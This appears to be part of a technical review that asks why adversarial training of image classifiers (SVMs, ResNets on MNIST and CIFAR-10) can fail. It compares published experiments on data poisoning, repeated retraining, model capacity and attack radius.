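The closest equivalent to the first round of best-response training for a large image classifier comes from research on data poisoning, where someone alters training data to make it useless. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10 and attacked all its training images with 250 steps of PGD. They then trained new networks from scratch on the attacked images with the original labels.

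| Training images | Accuracy of a new ResNet-18 on clean test images |
|---|---|
| clean | 94.6% |
| random noise, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 90.5% |
| attacked, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | 40.1% |
| attacked, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 6.3% |

The accuracy of 6.3% is below the 10% expected from guessing, and four other architectures reached between 6% and 11%. The new networks could not classify the clean versions of their own training images. When Fowl and colleagues gave each attacked image the wrong label that the first network had predicted, new networks did almost as well as with clean data. The attack had inserted features of another class, and the networks trained with the original labels had learned to associate those features with the original class.

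This resembles the sign change in the refitted SVM. A full refit can therefore damage deep networks too. However, Fowl and colleagues ran only one round and measured accuracy on clean images, so their experiment does not show whether repeated refits would cycle.

### Many rounds of retraining

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) alternated between attacking a convolutional network with FGSM and retraining it on an equal mix of clean and newly attacked images. They did this for 80 rounds on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10.

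The early rounds on MNIST look much like the SVM cycle. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, on pixel values between $-1$ and $1$, the first attack caused errors on 93.3% of test images. The first retraining reduced this to 1.1%, but after the second retraining the error rate under the first attack rose back to 90.4%. After 80 rounds it was 8.7%.

They also trained networks with a fresh FGSM attack before every gradient step. The next table compares error rates under a new FGSM attack on each network.

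| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | After one retraining | After the last retraining | New attack before every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 43.5% | 11.7% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 89.8% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 53.3% | 58.8% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 53.3% | 33.8% | 48.5% |

Attacking before every step did clearly better at the smaller radii, as the movement explanation predicts, but repeated retraining did better at the larger ones, contrary to that explanation. A low error under FGSM may not mean that a network is robust, however. When Hamm and Mehra trained a separate neural network to generate attacks of the same size, the MNIST network retrained 80 times with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ had a 100% error rate. The two training methods also differ in more than the time between attacks, because the step-by-step method left out the equal share of clean images used in repeated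 retraining.

Other experiments with repeated retraining found slow progress. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) describes 20 rounds of training a generator network to attack an image classifier, then retraining the classifier on the generator's output. In every round, the retrained classifier correctly classified nearly all the known attacked images, but the success of new attacks fell by only 25% from the first round to the last. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) likewise reports that retraining blocked about 90% of known attacks, but new ones remained easy to find.

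Keeping old attacks may make long intervals between attacks safer. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) took 5,000 gradient steps between attacks and trained on all the attacks so far, which approximates fictitious play. Each attack was universal, meaning it added the same perturbation to every image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network resisted new universal attacks better than a network from standard adversarial training, which showed no robustness to them. But the standard network had trained on a separate perturbation for each image, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of keeping old attacks, the number of steps and the type of attack.

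None of these experiments fully matches best-response training, which would require refitting a deep network to convergence for many rounds, each time on only the latest strong attacks. Hamm and Mehra come closest, but they used one-step attacks and clean images, and they do not say whether each retraining started from new weights. We found no published experiment that meets all these conditions.

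### Repeated steps when the attack keeps up

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) update the network's weights and the attack's perturbation together, repeating this $m$ times on each batch of images before moving to the next. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also supply the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. To keep the total number of updates constant, the method divides the number of epochs by $m$.

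The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD, with ordinary seven-step PGD training for comparison.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 15.4% |
| $m=4$ | 87.8% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 25.9% |
| $m=10$ | 83.9% | 46.3% | 25.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 22.8% |

Extra steps on the same images improved robustness up to $m=8$, whereas on MNIST every extra step on a fixed attack made the linear classifier less robust. Both results are consistent with the movement explanation, because the perturbation on the repeated images is never more than one weight update out of date.

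The replay count $m$ is also a poor measure of movement, because each replay strengthens the attack by another step as well as updating the weights. Replaying batches also lowers clean accuracy in training without attacks, although Shafahi and colleagues found little effect for small $m$. Isolating movement would require holding the perturbation fixed during the replays and comparing the result with their method at the same $m$.

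### What a larger model can do

A linear model can make itself safe from attacks on a feature only by giving it zero weight, since any other weight lets the attacker change the score by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. A network can use the feature and still be constant near every training point. Suppose the positive examples lie at $-3$ and $3$, the negative examples lie at 0, and $\varepsilon = 1$. Both classes have mean zero, so the feature is non-robust by Balcan and colleagues' definition, and no linear classifier separates the classes. But four ReLU units are enough to compute

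$$f(x) = -1 + 2\big[\max(0,|x|-1) - \max(0,|x|-2)\big],$$

which equals $1$ whenever $|x| \ge 2$ and $-1$ whenever $|x| \le 1$. No permitted perturbation changes the output on any training point.

However, capacity does not make full refitting safe. Every attack on this network does equally little damage, so the attacker might leave the data unchanged. A trainer who then refits from scratch could get $f(x) = \tfrac23|x| - 1$, which fits the clean data with gentler slopes but has a hinge loss of $\tfrac23$ on every point under attack. A trainer who instead keeps taking gradient steps on the hinge loss would stay at the constant solution, because the gradient there is zero.

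Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of capacity most cleanly, because they changed the width of a network while keeping the attack and the training procedure the same. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, they started with a network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled these sizes. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. In both cases, the loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

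PGD training of the smallest networks produced the constant classifiers already described. These networks were non-convex and were trained with only one step between attacks, so neither property guarantees a useful result. Wider networks trained only on clean images were also more robust to one-step attacks, especially attacks with small perturbations.

Depth seems to help as well. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that a deeper network gained more robustness from adversarial training than a smaller one and lost less clean accuracy. The networks were trained on one-step attacks and did not become robust to many-step ones.

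The theoretical support comes from Gao and colleagues' lower bound on the VC dimension needed for robust fitting, which is of order $nd$ for $n$ images with $d$ pixel values each. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, the size of CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million before constants. Ordinary fitting is possible with a VC dimension of order $n\ln n$, or about 540,000. For networks of fixed depth, the VC dimension is proportional to the number of parameters up to a logarithmic factor, so the bound implies that robust fitting can require many more parameters.

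The bound covers arbitrary labels, but real labels follow patterns, so a much smaller model may be enough for them. Gao and colleagues also note that greater capacity lowers the robust training loss much more than it improves robustness on new data.

### The radius and the features

The SVM failure also depends on the data. In the one-feature example, training with full refits converges if the radius is 0.5 instead of 2. When the weight is positive, the attack lowers the signed feature from 1 to 0.5, and refitting gives $w = 2$. This weight is also positive, so the next attack is the same and training has converged, with zero robust hinge loss. Starting from a negative weight, training takes one more round.

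The loss is just as convex as before and the trainer still moves all the way to the best fit, but the cycle disappears because the attacker can no longer reverse the feature. In this example, the model cycles at a damaging distance from the minimum only if the feature is non-robust and the model moves far between attacks. With many independent features, the sign-flip theorem applies to more weights when the radius is larger.

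Deep networks also lose robust accuracy at larger radii, even with the ten-step PGD training of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can recover the label. Hayes's ResNet-18, which never beat random guessing, was trained at $127/255$, almost at this limit.

A larger radius makes the task harder for every possible classifier, so these declines do not show that deep networks cycle at large radii. The experiment by Fowl and colleagues is closer to the SVM mechanism. When they doubled the radius from $4/255$ to $8/255$, the refitted network's accuracy fell from well above chance to below it, as expected if the attack had reversed more of the features.

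### How strong is the evidence for each explanation?

| Explanation | Proved | Measured | Conjectured or confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity causes the failure | False for linear models: small steps approach the minimum of the same convex loss | Fixed attacks harmed both logistic regression and a small network | Whether non-convexity helps in repeated full refits |
| Large movement between attacks | Small movements limit the error of an old attack; full refits can cycle | Extra steps per attack reduced robustness on MNIST | Repeated full refits of deep networks; replay also strengthens the attack |
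| Too little capacity | Robust fitting of arbitrary labels needs a larger VC dimension | Wider networks had a lower loss under the same PGD training | Whether extra capacity prevents cycling |
| Non-robust features and a large radius | Weights on independent non-robust features cannot keep their sign in a refitted SVM | Robust accuracy falls at larger radii | Whether deep networks fail for the same reason; the task also gets harder |

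The most familiar comparison, between Balcan and colleagues' SVM and Mądry and colleagues' deep networks, is also the most confounded, because the model, training procedure and data all differ. Even on MNIST, one experiment uses a linear model to separate two digits, while the other uses a convolutional network to recognise all ten. The steps-per-attack test is much smaller, but it changes only how long the trainer uses each attack and includes a control for the extra training.
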